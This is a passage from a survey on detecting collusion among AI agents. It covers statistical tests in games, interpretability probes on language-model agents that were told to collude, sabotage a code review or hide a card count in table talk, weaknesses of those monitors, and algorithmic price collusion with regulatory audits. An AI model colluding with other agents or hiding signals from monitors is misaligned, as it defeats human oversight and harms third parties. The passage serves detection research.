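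Colluders who share randomness are easier to detect. In the game of Matching, where the odd one out gets nothing, two partners can gain by following one hidden coin. The visible state does not reveal the coin, so their actions still share 1 bit after the correction:

| | Mutual information | After taking the visible state into account |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who respond alike to a visible coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
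| Colluders with an agreed response to a visible coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Partners who follow one hidden coin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Players who each toss their own coin | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The partners with the hidden coin could toss it a hundred times the night before and memorise the results. Their plan would then specify one action for each round, so anyone who treated the round number as part of the state would find 0 bits, while an investigator who pooled all the rounds would find the full 1 bit. Pooling is sensible in Matching because the round number gives honest players no reason to prefer either action, but the decision to pool rests on a judgement about what honest players would respond to.

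This judgement is much harder in chess, because positions rarely repeat. If an investigator sees each position only once, the position seems to determine every action, and the estimate is 0 bits regardless of who is playing. To get a useful estimate, the investigator has to group similar positions, such as those in which First has an undefended piece. If the groups ignore something that honest players respond to, those players will look like colluders again.

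In games where players move in turn, even a hidden coin leaves no trace of this kind. Suppose Middle and Last use one to choose between two joint attacks on First. Middle's move reveals which attack the coin chose, and Last sees the move before replying. If Middle had tossed a private coin instead and Last had followed Middle's lead, the same games would occur with the same probabilities. This is true of any joint plan when the players move one at a time and everyone sees every move. So conditional mutual information suits rock-paper-scissors and Matching, where players choose simultaneously, but it can't detect a prearranged alliance in sannin shogi or four-player chess.

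### The same moves under different aims

An investigator who knew a player's policy exactly might still not know why the player followed it. Laasonen and Smed (2013) observed in *Detecting a Colluding Subset in a Simple Two-Dimensional Game* that detecting colluders can require understanding their motivation, which is often difficult even for humans.

Middle's counterattack illustrates the difficulty. By counterattacking rather than defending, Middle scores 3 instead of 4, and Last scores 5 instead of 0. If Middle values Last's points at some fraction $\lambda$ of its own, as the poker colluders did, it prefers to counterattack when $3 + 5\lambda > 4$, or $\lambda > 1/5$. If Middle had defended, we could not conclude that it was neutral, because it might still value Last's points at one tenth of its own.

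Alternatively, Middle may not care about Last and may just want First to lose. Suppose Middle values its own points but subtracts $m$ times First's points. All three scores add up to 9, so First's score is $9 - u_M - u_L$, where $u_M$ and $u_L$ are the scores of Middle and Last. What Middle wants to maximise is then

$$u_M - m(9 - u_M - u_L) = (1+m)\left(u_M + \frac{m}{1+m}\,u_L\right) - 9m.$$

For any fixed $m$, this is largest exactly when the expression in the large brackets is largest. That expression describes a player who values each of Last's points at $m/(1+m)$ of one of its own. A grudge against First with $m = 1/4$ therefore produces the same choices as a favour to Last with $\lambda = 1/5$. This is true in every position, so no record of games between these three players, however long, can distinguish the two. The poker colluders' $\lambda$ of 0.9 is equivalent to a grudge with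 $m = 9$.

Players may also help one another without intending to. The suspicious programs in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* were low-ranked and cooperated with two others. The two that benefited had routines for restoring cooperation after a breakdown, whose moves happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in the low-ranked programs.

### Evidence that narrows the explanations

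Changing the players can help distinguish a grudge from favouritism, which can look the same within one group. If Middle has a grudge against First, it should keep attacking First after a stranger replaces Last. If Middle is favouring Last, the favours should stop when Last leaves, or continue when the two play together in another game. With four players, an investigator may not need to replace anyone, because a player with a grudge against Blue has no particular reason to help Yellow rather than Green.

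The poker data already contain some evidence of this type. The strong right-helper appears in three of the five pairs with the highest Total Impact, each time with a different partner, while each strong colluder appears in the top five only with its own partner. An investigator would therefore have had good reason to suspect the colluders more than the accidental helpers, even though some of their scores were similar. The comparison doesn't prove an agreement, because a program might also favour one partner because it recognised a copy of itself.

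Payoff effects and dependence between actions also help correct each other's errors. Mutual information can't distinguish Ben copying Ann from Ben beating her, but a collusion table can. One player's blunders may repeatedly benefit another and raise their scores in the table, even without collusion. If the two players move simultaneously and their actions are independent given the state, they are not sharing a hidden signal, though they may have a fixed plan.

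Investigators who control the programs can also force one of them to break a suspected arrangement and watch whether its partner punishes it, as economists have done with pricing programs. A record of undisturbed play may never contain such a break.

### Testing for an unknown group

If the players are language models, an investigator with access to them can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose and colleagues treat detecting collusion as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that nobody is colluding, and the alternative is that some group of at least two agents is. A good test raises few false alarms and catches as many real cases as possible.

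If only one group could be colluding, and the investigator knew how the evidence behaves with and without collusion, the best test would compare the probability of the observed evidence in the two cases. No other test with the same rate of false alarms could catch more collusion. But four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. The investigator can use the group that fits the evidence best or average over all the groups, and neither method is guaranteed to be the best test for every possible group.

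Rose and colleagues know of no single best test for this problem and think it likely that none exists. Which test works better depends on how often the agents collude and how much collusion raises their suspicion scores, which the investigator doesn't know. Suppose an agent receives a suspicion score in each of 100 rounds, and honest scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent colludes in one round and its score jumps by 6, the investigator can detect it from the highest score, but the total rises by only 6 against ordinary variation of about 10. If it colludes in every round and each score rises by 0.5, the highest score hardly changes, but the total rises by 50.

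### What activations reveal

Rose and colleagues gave each agent a suspicion score using a probe, a simple classifier they trained to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. They combined the agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or the gap between the top two agents and the bottom two. In one other method, they measured how similar the agents' activations were, without using the scores.

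Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. In Core, which supplied the training data, four agents sit on a committee and two of them have secret instructions to steer its decision. Transfer contains different tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. In Stego, the agents play blackjack, and one of them hides the running card count in its table talk so that a partner knows how much to bet.

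The researchers report a measure called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Core, the best method reached 1.00 for all four models tested. On the other parts, the best results were:

| Model | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
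| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The Stego results are impressive because the public conversation reveals so little. Even with examples of collusion to learn from, a Claude Sonnet model reading the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs. But the best method for each model in the table was chosen after the fact. Comparing the similarity of activations was the best method on Transfer for GPT-OSS (0.72) and the worst for Qwen (0.48). An investigator who had to choose a method in advance might do much worse than the best results in the table.

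A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of innocent runs, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the colluding Transfer runs on Llama. If one run in a thousand involved collusion, only about one alarm in 27 would be correct. On Stego, one method caught every colluding run at the same false-alarm rate.

In all these tests, the colluders had instructions to collude, so Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on a task without such instructions. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software error kept them from sending enough of it for a proper check, and they sometimes approved it anyway. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, another reached 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. The agents mentioned the collusion in their explanations or reflections in only 2 of the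 229 rounds labelled as collusive.

These weaker results are ambiguous. The probes may have learned to recognise agents following secret instructions, in which case they wouldn't help detect a habit that two agents had fallen into without being told to. The label is also doubtful, because it covers rounds in which only one agent approved work it couldn't check, and the researchers say some approvals may have been poor judgement. If so, a probe that found no deception in those cases was working correctly.

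### Finding a pair without labelled examples

Training a probe requires examples of known colluders, which investigators may not have for a new kind of collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, tried to detect collusion without such examples, using a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

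Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders in Core had activations corresponding to words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. This gap probably overstates the difference, because the researchers chose the words partly because they were unusually common among those colluders. In a more direct test on Stego, they swapped the directions for "negative" and "hot", the names of the lowest and highest ranges of the card count, in the receiving agent's activations. The agent then read 57 per cent of negative counts as hot, up from 2 per cent. Swapping the directions for random words had no such effect, so the activations for "negative" and "hot" helped determine how the agent decoded the signal.

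Their detector, J-PACT, scores each pair of agents by how much more strongly they share concepts with each other than with the remaining agents. Like the Marginal Impact score, it compares a pair with outsiders, but it uses the agents' internal representations instead of their effects on one another's payoffs. Averaged over four models, its AUROC was 0.92 on Core and 0.99 on Stego, close to the trained probes' 0.99 and 1.00. On Core, it rose from 0.78 with one observed round to 0.92 with three.

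On Transfer, J-PACT scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, while the trained probes averaged 0.73. The method assumes that honest agents have the same role, so that no honest pair has a special reason to think alike. Transfer breaks this assumption by giving agents different jobs, and it provides only one observation of each agent.

With four agents, J-PACT also can't tell a colluding pair from the other two agents, because it compares each pair with the other. In four-player chess, it might group Red with Yellow and Blue with Green without showing which pair was colluding. It might produce the same grouping even if nobody was colluding, because opposite players have good reasons to attack the same neighbours, and honest players who notice this will be thinking about the same things.

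## Pricing games: collusion without any agreement

Sellers who post their prices online also play on a visible board, since each can look up what the others charge without meeting them. They can't see one another's costs or how a rival would respond to a price cut. Higher prices harm the customers.

In the United States, sellers who agree to fix prices break the law. But tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by watching one another, is not illegal in itself, according to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024). The paper quotes a judge's explanation that courts have no workable remedy because they can't order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Pricing programs make this gap in the law more important, since they can reach high prices without any agreement.

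### A market with two sellers

Hartline and colleagues illustrate their work with a market of two sellers, described here in cents. In each round, one customer arrives and values each seller's product at between 0 and 100 cents, with all values equally likely. The customer buys the product whose value to them exceeds its price by more, or nothing if both products cost more than they are worth to that customer. Seller 1 pays 10 cents per unit, and Seller 2 pays 20 cents.

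Suppose prices move in steps of 5 cents. In the competitive outcome, Seller 1 charges 50 and Seller 2 charges 55, and neither could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. In the monopoly outcome, they charge the prices that would maximise their total profit, which are 60 and 65. The table gives average profits per customer, in cents:

| Prices of Sellers 1 and 2 | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Total | Profit index |
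|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 55 | 15.95 | 11.42 | 27.37 | 0 |
| 55 and 60 | 16.65 | 12.00 | 28.65 | 0.72 |
| 60 and 65 | 16.94 | 12.21 | 29.14 | 1 |

The profit index shows how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, define it as

$$\frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average profit per seller, $\bar r^N$ is its competitive level and $\bar r^M$ is its monopoly level. Using totals instead of averages gives the same answer, so the index in the middle row is (28.65 − 27.37)/(29.14 − 27.37), or 0.72. Prices there are only halfway to the monopoly level, but the sellers already have nearly three quarters of the extra profit. Customers do worse as the index rises. At the competitive prices, 27.5 per cent of them leave without buying anything, compared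 with 39 per cent at the monopoly prices.

Averaging sellers' scores can hide very different behaviour. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, point out that two sellers who each score 0.1 have the same average as two who score −0.1 and 0.3, although the seller scoring −0.1 is doing worse than under competition. They use a different kind of mean, which gives 0.1 for the equal pair and about 0.01 for the unequal one.

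The monopoly prices are weakly collusive relative to the competitive ones, but each seller can gain by undercutting the other. If Seller 2 stays at 65, Seller 1 can raise its profit from 16.94 to 17.55 by cutting its price to 50. Nothing discourages this in a single round, but in a repeated game the sellers could respond to any cut by charging competitive prices for one round. Seller 1 would then gain 0.61 cents from a cut and lose 0.99 in the next round, while Seller 2 would gain 0.74 and lose 0.79. One round of punishment is enough to deter both sellers if they value the next round's profit almost as much as this round's.

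### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this kind of arrangement by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every situation $s$ and price $p$. Here the situation is the recent prices of all the sellers. After each round, the program updates one entry:

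$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\Big[\text{profit} + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces old, $\delta$ is the weight on future profit, and $s'$ is the situation in the next round. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. Collusion was still substantial when there were three or four sellers and when the sellers had different costs.

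Calvano and colleagues did not consider the high prices enough to prove collusion. In an earlier study by other researchers, programs with no memory of past actions, and so no way to punish rivals, had restricted output even more than programs with a memory. Those programs may simply have failed to learn their best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of their programs to cut its price. The rival cut its price too, and after a limited period of punishment both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

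According to Luo and colleagues, the programs took around 1.5 million rounds to reach collusion, which would be nearly three years if prices changed every minute. Hartline and colleagues also cite later work that disputes whether the simulations show programs of this type systematically learning collusive strategies. Other work they cite attributes some apparently collusive prices to programs that hadn't explored enough alternatives.

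### What a forced price cut reveals

Suppose Seller 1 charges 60 and Seller 2 charges 65 in every round for a year. Seller 1 may be ready to punish any price cut, or it may charge 60 regardless of what Seller 2 does. The record is the same either way, because Seller 2 never cuts its price. Measuring the dependence between their prices can't distinguish the two cases, since prices that never change have zero mutual information.

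An investigator who controls Seller 2 can lower its price to 55 for one round and see what Seller 1 does next. Repeating this gives two sets of responses, those that follow a cut and those that don't. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* measures the difference between them with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each action. Suppose Seller 1 charges 60 in 95 per cent of rounds and 50 in the rest when there has been no cut, but charges 60 in 15 per cent and 50 in 85 per cent after one. The distance is then 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means completely different behaviour. If the record contains no cuts, one of the two sets is empty and the distance can't be calculated.

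A seller may also have an innocent reason to respond to a price cut, such as keeping its customers, so the investigator has to work out what a competitive seller would have done. In this market, Seller 1's most profitable price in a single round is 50, whether Seller 2 charges 55, 60 or 65. A competitive Seller 1 would already have been charging 50, so a drop from 60 to 50 after a cut is not an ordinary adjustment to a cheaper rival. The same response would be weaker evidence of collusion in a market where the best price depends more on what rivals charge.

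### When punishment is part of the definition

In September 2026, *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposed a formal definition of collusion that requires both punishment and harm to a third party. The definition starts with a plan for the whole repeated game. The players follow a path of joint actions $Q^0$ until a single player $j$ departs from it, then switch to a path $Q^j$ that punishes player $j$. The plan is a simple penal code if no player can ever gain by departing from it, even during a punishment. It is trivial if the punishment paths are the same as $Q^0$, so that departing changes nothing.

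Let $w(q(t))$ be the third party's welfare in round $t$, and let $\delta$ again be the weight on the future. The total welfare from a path $Q$ is

$$W(Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} w(q(t)).$$

Let $Q^{\text{Nash}}$ be the path on which everyone plays the single-round equilibrium in every round. The players are colluding if their plan is a nontrivial simple penal code and the third party does worse on the planned path $Q^0$ than on $Q^{\text{Nash}}$, that is, $W(Q^0) < W(Q^{\text{Nash}})$. In the two-seller market, the plan to charge 60 and 65, with one round at 50 and 55 after any price cut, meets this definition if $\delta$ is at least about 0.95.

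The definition excludes threats that the punisher would be better off not carrying out. Tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can rely on such a threat. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so a far-sighted opponent who expects retaliation does best to cooperate. But if the opponent defects once, the tit-for-tat player may do better by forgiving it than by starting a cycle of retaliation.

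Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among the pairs of trained pricing policies they examined, and they suggest that realistic collusion may not depend on them. If they are right, programs could earn close to monopoly profits and still not meet the September 2026 paper's definition. The finding also casts doubt on that paper's modelling assumption that Q-learning programs which reach collusive outcomes have in effect learned a simple penal code. The paper bases this assumption on the punishments Calvano and colleagues observed and doesn't claim to have proved it.

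Markets with a closing date raise the same problem. Friedrich and colleagues trained programs to sell a fixed number of airline tickets before departure. No one can punish a price cut in the last round, so fully rational sellers would cut their prices then. Expecting this, they would also cut prices in the round before, and so on back to the first. Two common types of learning program still learned to collude and to punish price cuts, perhaps because they learned imperfectly and each sales period was long enough.

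*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* also aims to prevent collusion by subtracting a penalty from a program's reward when the program responds differently to price cuts than to cooperation. This substantially reduced collusion in the paper's simulations, but the theoretical guarantee covers only collusion that depends on threats of punishment.

### Meeting an unfamiliar competitor

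Programs that train together may adapt to each other's particular behavior. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested colluding programs in new environments and found that collusion consistently broke down into competitive pricing. The programs had overfitted, learning strategies too specific to their training rivals. Restricting the strategies available to them made collusion more robust. According to Luo and colleagues, collusion can also return after roughly 40,000 rounds if the programs keep learning.

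Luo and colleagues also studied whether firms would choose collusive programs. In their experiments, a firm chose a type of pretrained policy and a rule for adapting it to a new opponent. The researchers grouped the policies by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it resisted exploitation by an opponent. They then simulated matches between the possible choices and looked for equilibria.

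When the firms had equal costs, each of the three kinds of program tested, including large language models, had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. When costs were unequal, rational choices substantially reduced collusion. This qualifies the earlier result of Calvano and colleagues, who gave both sellers the same type of program. Q-learning programs also colluded less when they had less time to interact. The language models that had colluded more before the match tended to resume colluding even after an opponent exploited them.

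Results for two programs may not apply to a market where a program competes with a person. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that outcomes in these mixed markets vary greatly because people use very different strategies against the programs.

### High prices from learning in step

Programs can also reach high prices when they have no information about their rivals' prices, or about whether they have rivals at all. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studied pairs of bandit algorithms, which record what each of their own actions has earned and favour those that have earned the most. The programs repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each chose a high or low price. Some pairs settled on the high price, even though the low price earns more whatever the rival does.

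A numerical example shows how this happens. Suppose each seller earns 0.6 if both choose the high price and 0.3 if both choose the low one. If they choose differently, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Let $m$ be the share of rounds in which the rival matches a program's choice, and assume it is the same for both prices. The program's average earnings are then

$$\text{high price: } 0.6m, \qquad \text{low price: } 0.3m + (1-m) = 1 - 0.7m.$$

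The program wrongly rates the high price as better whenever $m$ is above about 0.77, because it rarely charges the low price while its rival charges the high one. Douglas and colleagues call this matching of prices "synchronicity" and the result "naive collusion."

Two identical programs with no randomness always choose the same price, because they make the same first choice, receive the same payoff and so make the same next choice. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end up at the high price. If both programs keep choosing at random some of the time, they repeatedly choose different prices and learn that the low price pays better, so in the long run they never collude. Programs whose randomness fades away sometimes collude, depending on their early choices. Firms have a reason to avoid permanent randomness, because it means sometimes making choices they already believe are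 worse.

It is disputed whether this counts as collusion. Customers pay the same high price whatever produced it. But neither program threatens the other, and Douglas and colleagues stress that each acts on its own. Courts look for circumstantial evidence of an agreement, such as attempts to communicate or conduct that makes sense only as part of a joint plan, and much of this evidence would be missing here.

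A short forced price cut could distinguish naive collusion from punishment. Suppose a bandit that simply compares average earnings has charged the high price for 1,000 rounds and earned 0.6 each time. If we force its rival to charge the low price for ten rounds, the bandit's average for the high price falls only to 0.594, so it would keep charging that price. If we keep the rival's price low for more than 1,000 rounds, the average falls below 0.3 and the bandit may switch to the low price, which an observer could mistake for retaliation.

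### Why inspecting the inputs may not be enough

If programs use rivals' prices to decide when to punish them, a regulator might consider hiding those prices. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington suggested that the right rule for the simple market Calvano and colleagues had studied would be to prohibit programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices, but he said he wasn't recommending this rule in practice.

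*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that the rule could fail even in that simple market. In its simulations, each program could see only its own past prices, yet the programs still learned to keep prices high by punishing themselves after cutting their own price. They had no strategic reason to do this, because a rival that couldn't see the cut wouldn't retaliate. The programs had learned that a price cut led to lower profits, but not that they could avoid the loss by changing what they did next. An investigator who checked only the programs' inputs would find nothing suspicious.

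A forced cut to the rival's price wouldn't reveal self-punishment either, because the program can't see that cut. The investigator would have to force the program to cut its own price, then track the prices it sets afterward.

Courthoud proposed another test, in which one program is retrained against a rival whose strategy stays fixed. In the simulations, programs that had been colluding found more profitable strategies when retrained, while competitive programs did not. Retraining takes a lot of resources and would require control of every program in the market, so Courthoud also developed a version that uses past data from a single firm. According to a summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, programs experiment with different prices while learning, and an observer can use these natural experiments to estimate how they would behave in other situations.

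The retraining test can miss the arrangements that the September 2026 definition covers. If two sellers follow a true simple penal code, neither can gain by departing from it, so a retrained program would find nothing to exploit. The test works when colluding programs have weaknesses. According to Courthoud's summary, they may, because their designers didn't build them to find strategies that nobody can exploit.

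### Certifying a seller from its own sales

Hartline and colleagues define a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable ones available, given its rivals' prices and customers' demand at the time. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do.

The relevant measure is regret, the extra profit the seller could have earned by charging something else. The table shows what happens to Seller 1 at different prices when Seller 2 charges 65, with profits again in cents per customer:

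| Seller 1's price | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers who buy from it | 43.9% | 38.9% | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| Profit if each unit costs 10 cents | 17.55 | 17.49 | 16.94 | 15.88 |
| Profit if each unit costs 25 cents | 10.97 | 11.66 | 11.86 | 11.55 |

At its true cost of 10 cents, Seller 1 earns 16.94 by charging 60 and could have earned 17.55 by charging 50, so its regret is 0.61. Regret holds the rival's price fixed and deliberately ignores retaliation, so that it includes the current-round profit a seller gives up to avoid punishment. A measure that allowed for the rival's response would show no regret when the threat of punishment succeeds in keeping prices high.

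The full measure, called calibrated regret, uses a rule $\sigma$ that replaces each price the seller used with another price. Over $T$ rounds, it is

$$\max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big],$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$ and $u_t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in that round. A weaker measure compares the seller's record only with charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass this weaker test. Suppose Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and charges everyone else 66, the same as Seller 2. No single price would have done better, because the low price attracts extra customers. But Seller 1 could have earned more by charging 60 whenever it charged 66, and calibrated regret detects this.

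The measure also allows sellers' prices to move together for ordinary reasons. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more during the week because they all know demand is higher then.

To calculate regret, an auditor needs to know how many customers would have bought at prices the seller didn't charge. If the seller chooses its prices partly at random and records the probabilities, the auditor can estimate this from the seller's own data, without the program's code or the other sellers' data. Suppose Seller 1 charges 50 cents with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds. It might charge that price 100 times and make 44 sales. Dividing 44 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 440 sales if it had charged 50 cents in all 1,000 rounds, or 44 per cent of customers.

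The auditor may not know the seller's cost either, so it considers every cost in a plausible range and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. If that regret is low enough, the seller is "plausibly non-collusive". For example, if the auditor thought Seller 1's cost might be 25 cents per unit, Seller 1's price of 60 cents would be the best in the table and its regret would be zero.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulated a two-seller market 100 times, for a million rounds each. Their Q-learning programs had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't punish specific price cuts, but most pairs still settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents at its true cost of 10 cents and about 0.3 cents at an assumed cost of 30 cents. If the audit's regret threshold were 0.6 cents, the seller would fail if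 the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor allowed for a cost of 30 cents. The researchers recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market before relying on the audit result.

The 2025 paper also relaxed the original audit's requirement that sellers must sometimes charge every possible price. For a price the seller never tried, the refined audit assumes the highest sales consistent with the data, which places the burden of proof on the seller. Suppose Seller 1 always charges the competitive price of 50 cents and sells to 40 per cent of customers, while Seller 2 charges 55. The auditor must allow that just as many customers might have paid Seller 1 95 cents, which would have doubled its profit. Seller 1 would fail the audit despite having done nothing wrong, unless it had tried enough other prices to show that they were worse.

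The amount of data needed may be a serious obstacle. With 19 possible prices, each charged at least 1 per cent of the time, the paper's formula guarantees a result at 95 per cent confidence and a threshold of 0.6 cents only after about 1.8 trillion rounds. That is the worst case, and a practical test might need far less data, but the researchers acknowledge that their method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

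### The same prices under three definitions

We can now compare definitions based on outcomes, punishment strategies and regret. Except where the table says otherwise, the auditor knows the sellers' costs and has enough data:

| Case | Prices above the competitive level? | Harmful punishment scheme? | High regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers charge 60 and 65 under a credible threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
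| Sellers charge 60 and 65 under a threat not worth carrying out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bandits reach 60 and 65 by learning in step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seller 1 charges 60 under a credible threat, but its cost could be 25 | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Seller 1 charges 40 by mistake while Seller 2 charges 55 | No | No | Yes |

The outcome definition is the easiest to apply, but it treats mistakes and naive learning the same as a deliberate cartel. It can also miss a cartel while its members are punishing someone, because their prices may then be at the competitive level.

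The strategy definition does not count sellers as colluding when their high prices have nothing to do with threats. As a result, it also excludes self-punishment and naive collusion, which harm customers just as much. It excludes effective threats too if carrying them out would be irrational, although a regulator would probably want to stop those as well.

The regret definition covers all these cases when costs are known, but it also rejects sellers who are merely incompetent. In the last row, Seller 1's regret is about 1 cent per customer, which is more than when it charged the collusive price of 60. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because firms use pricing programs to maximise profit and good ones are available. The more worrying error is accepting colluders who behave as though their costs were higher than they are.

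An auditor who wants to rule out collusion has to test all the sellers, because low regret for one seller doesn't show that the whole market is competitive. A rival may be leading that seller's program towards high prices, although the rival would then have high regret and fail its own audit. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their pricing approaches an equilibrium of the single-round game, in which no seller can gain by changing its price, even after taking account of what that price reveals about the others' prices.

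The audit also certifies only what a seller did during a particular period. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They argue that observable data can't support a stricter judgement, because the record doesn't show what the other program would have done.

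## Cooperative tasks: shared conventions and coalitions within a team

In a cooperative game, where all players receive the same payoff, partners can coordinate as closely as sellers who collude at their customers' expense in a pricing game, but without harming anyone. Their success may still depend on a shared history that a stranger lacks, and an investigator looking for colluders may notice that dependence.

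### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Players who choose different levers get nothing. Both can see all the levers and know what each one is worth.

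Suppose a developer trains a program by self-play, where it controls both players and learns whatever earns the most. It will settle on one of the nine better levers, perhaps the third, and score 1 in every round. Another developer's program may settle on the seventh. The two programs will score nothing when paired, even though each plays perfectly with itself. Programs trained separately will match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

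The tenth lever is a good choice even if the partner probably won't choose it. Suppose the partner chooses it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Choosing the tenth lever then earns $0.9q$ on average, and choosing any other earns $(1-q)/9$, so the tenth is better whenever $q$ is above about 0.11.

People might do even better by choosing the first lever or the middle one, just as friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the players share only the rules and payoffs, not labels for the levers.

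Their training method, other-play, prepares a program for a partner who may have labelled things differently. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs of a game unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of reshuffling the nine equal levers. If $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the payoff the partners expect from their two policies, self-play looks for the joint policy that maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play maximises

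$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

the average payoff when a randomly chosen relabelling $\phi$ changes the partner's policy. A program that always chooses the third lever scores only 1/9 by this measure, because the reshuffled partner could end up at any of the nine. Reshuffling never moves the tenth lever, so a program that always chooses it scores 0.9.

Other-play still requires some agreement, since both developers must use it. But they agree only on how to train their programs, which covers any game, including ones neither has seen. Hu and colleagues show that if one developer uses other-play, the other can't do better with a different training method, as long as neither can rely on labels.

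Even this agreement can be incomplete. Suppose an eleventh lever also gives a reward of 0.9 if both players choose it, but −0.1 if only one does. No relabelling can swap it with the tenth, because their rewards differ. Always choosing the tenth and always choosing the eleventh both score 0.9 under other-play, so two programs trained this way might still choose different levers. *A New Formalism, Method And Open Issues For Zero-shot Coordination* identifies this general problem and adds a rule for breaking such ties.

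### How unfamiliar partners expose a convention

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Always choosing the third lever is a convention because eight others would have worked equally well and neither partner gains by switching alone. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such arbitrary habits "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*.

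Researchers look for conventions by training a program several times from different random starting points. They compare its average score with the partner it trained with (self-play) to that with partners from the other training runs (cross-play). In the lever game, programs trained by self-play average 1 with their own partners and 0.11 with others, a gap of 0.89. Programs trained by other-play average 0.9 in both cases, a gap of zero.

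*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applied this test to simulated drivers that had learned by driving among copies of themselves. Across five separate training runs, cross-play results closely matched self-play results, which suggests the drivers didn't depend on habits specific to one run.

The test can miss a convention that every training run shares. If a program breaks ties by taking the first lever in its list, all its runs will choose that lever and the gap will be zero, even though someone else's program may choose a different lever. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore proposes pairing programs that use the same training method but differ in the details of their code.

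A large gap can have causes other than convention. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that an unfamiliar partner may lead a program into situations it never met in training. The program may simply play those situations badly. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* measures conventions without swapping partners, by comparing players' actual failure rate with the rate predicted for players who interpret one another's actions only literally.

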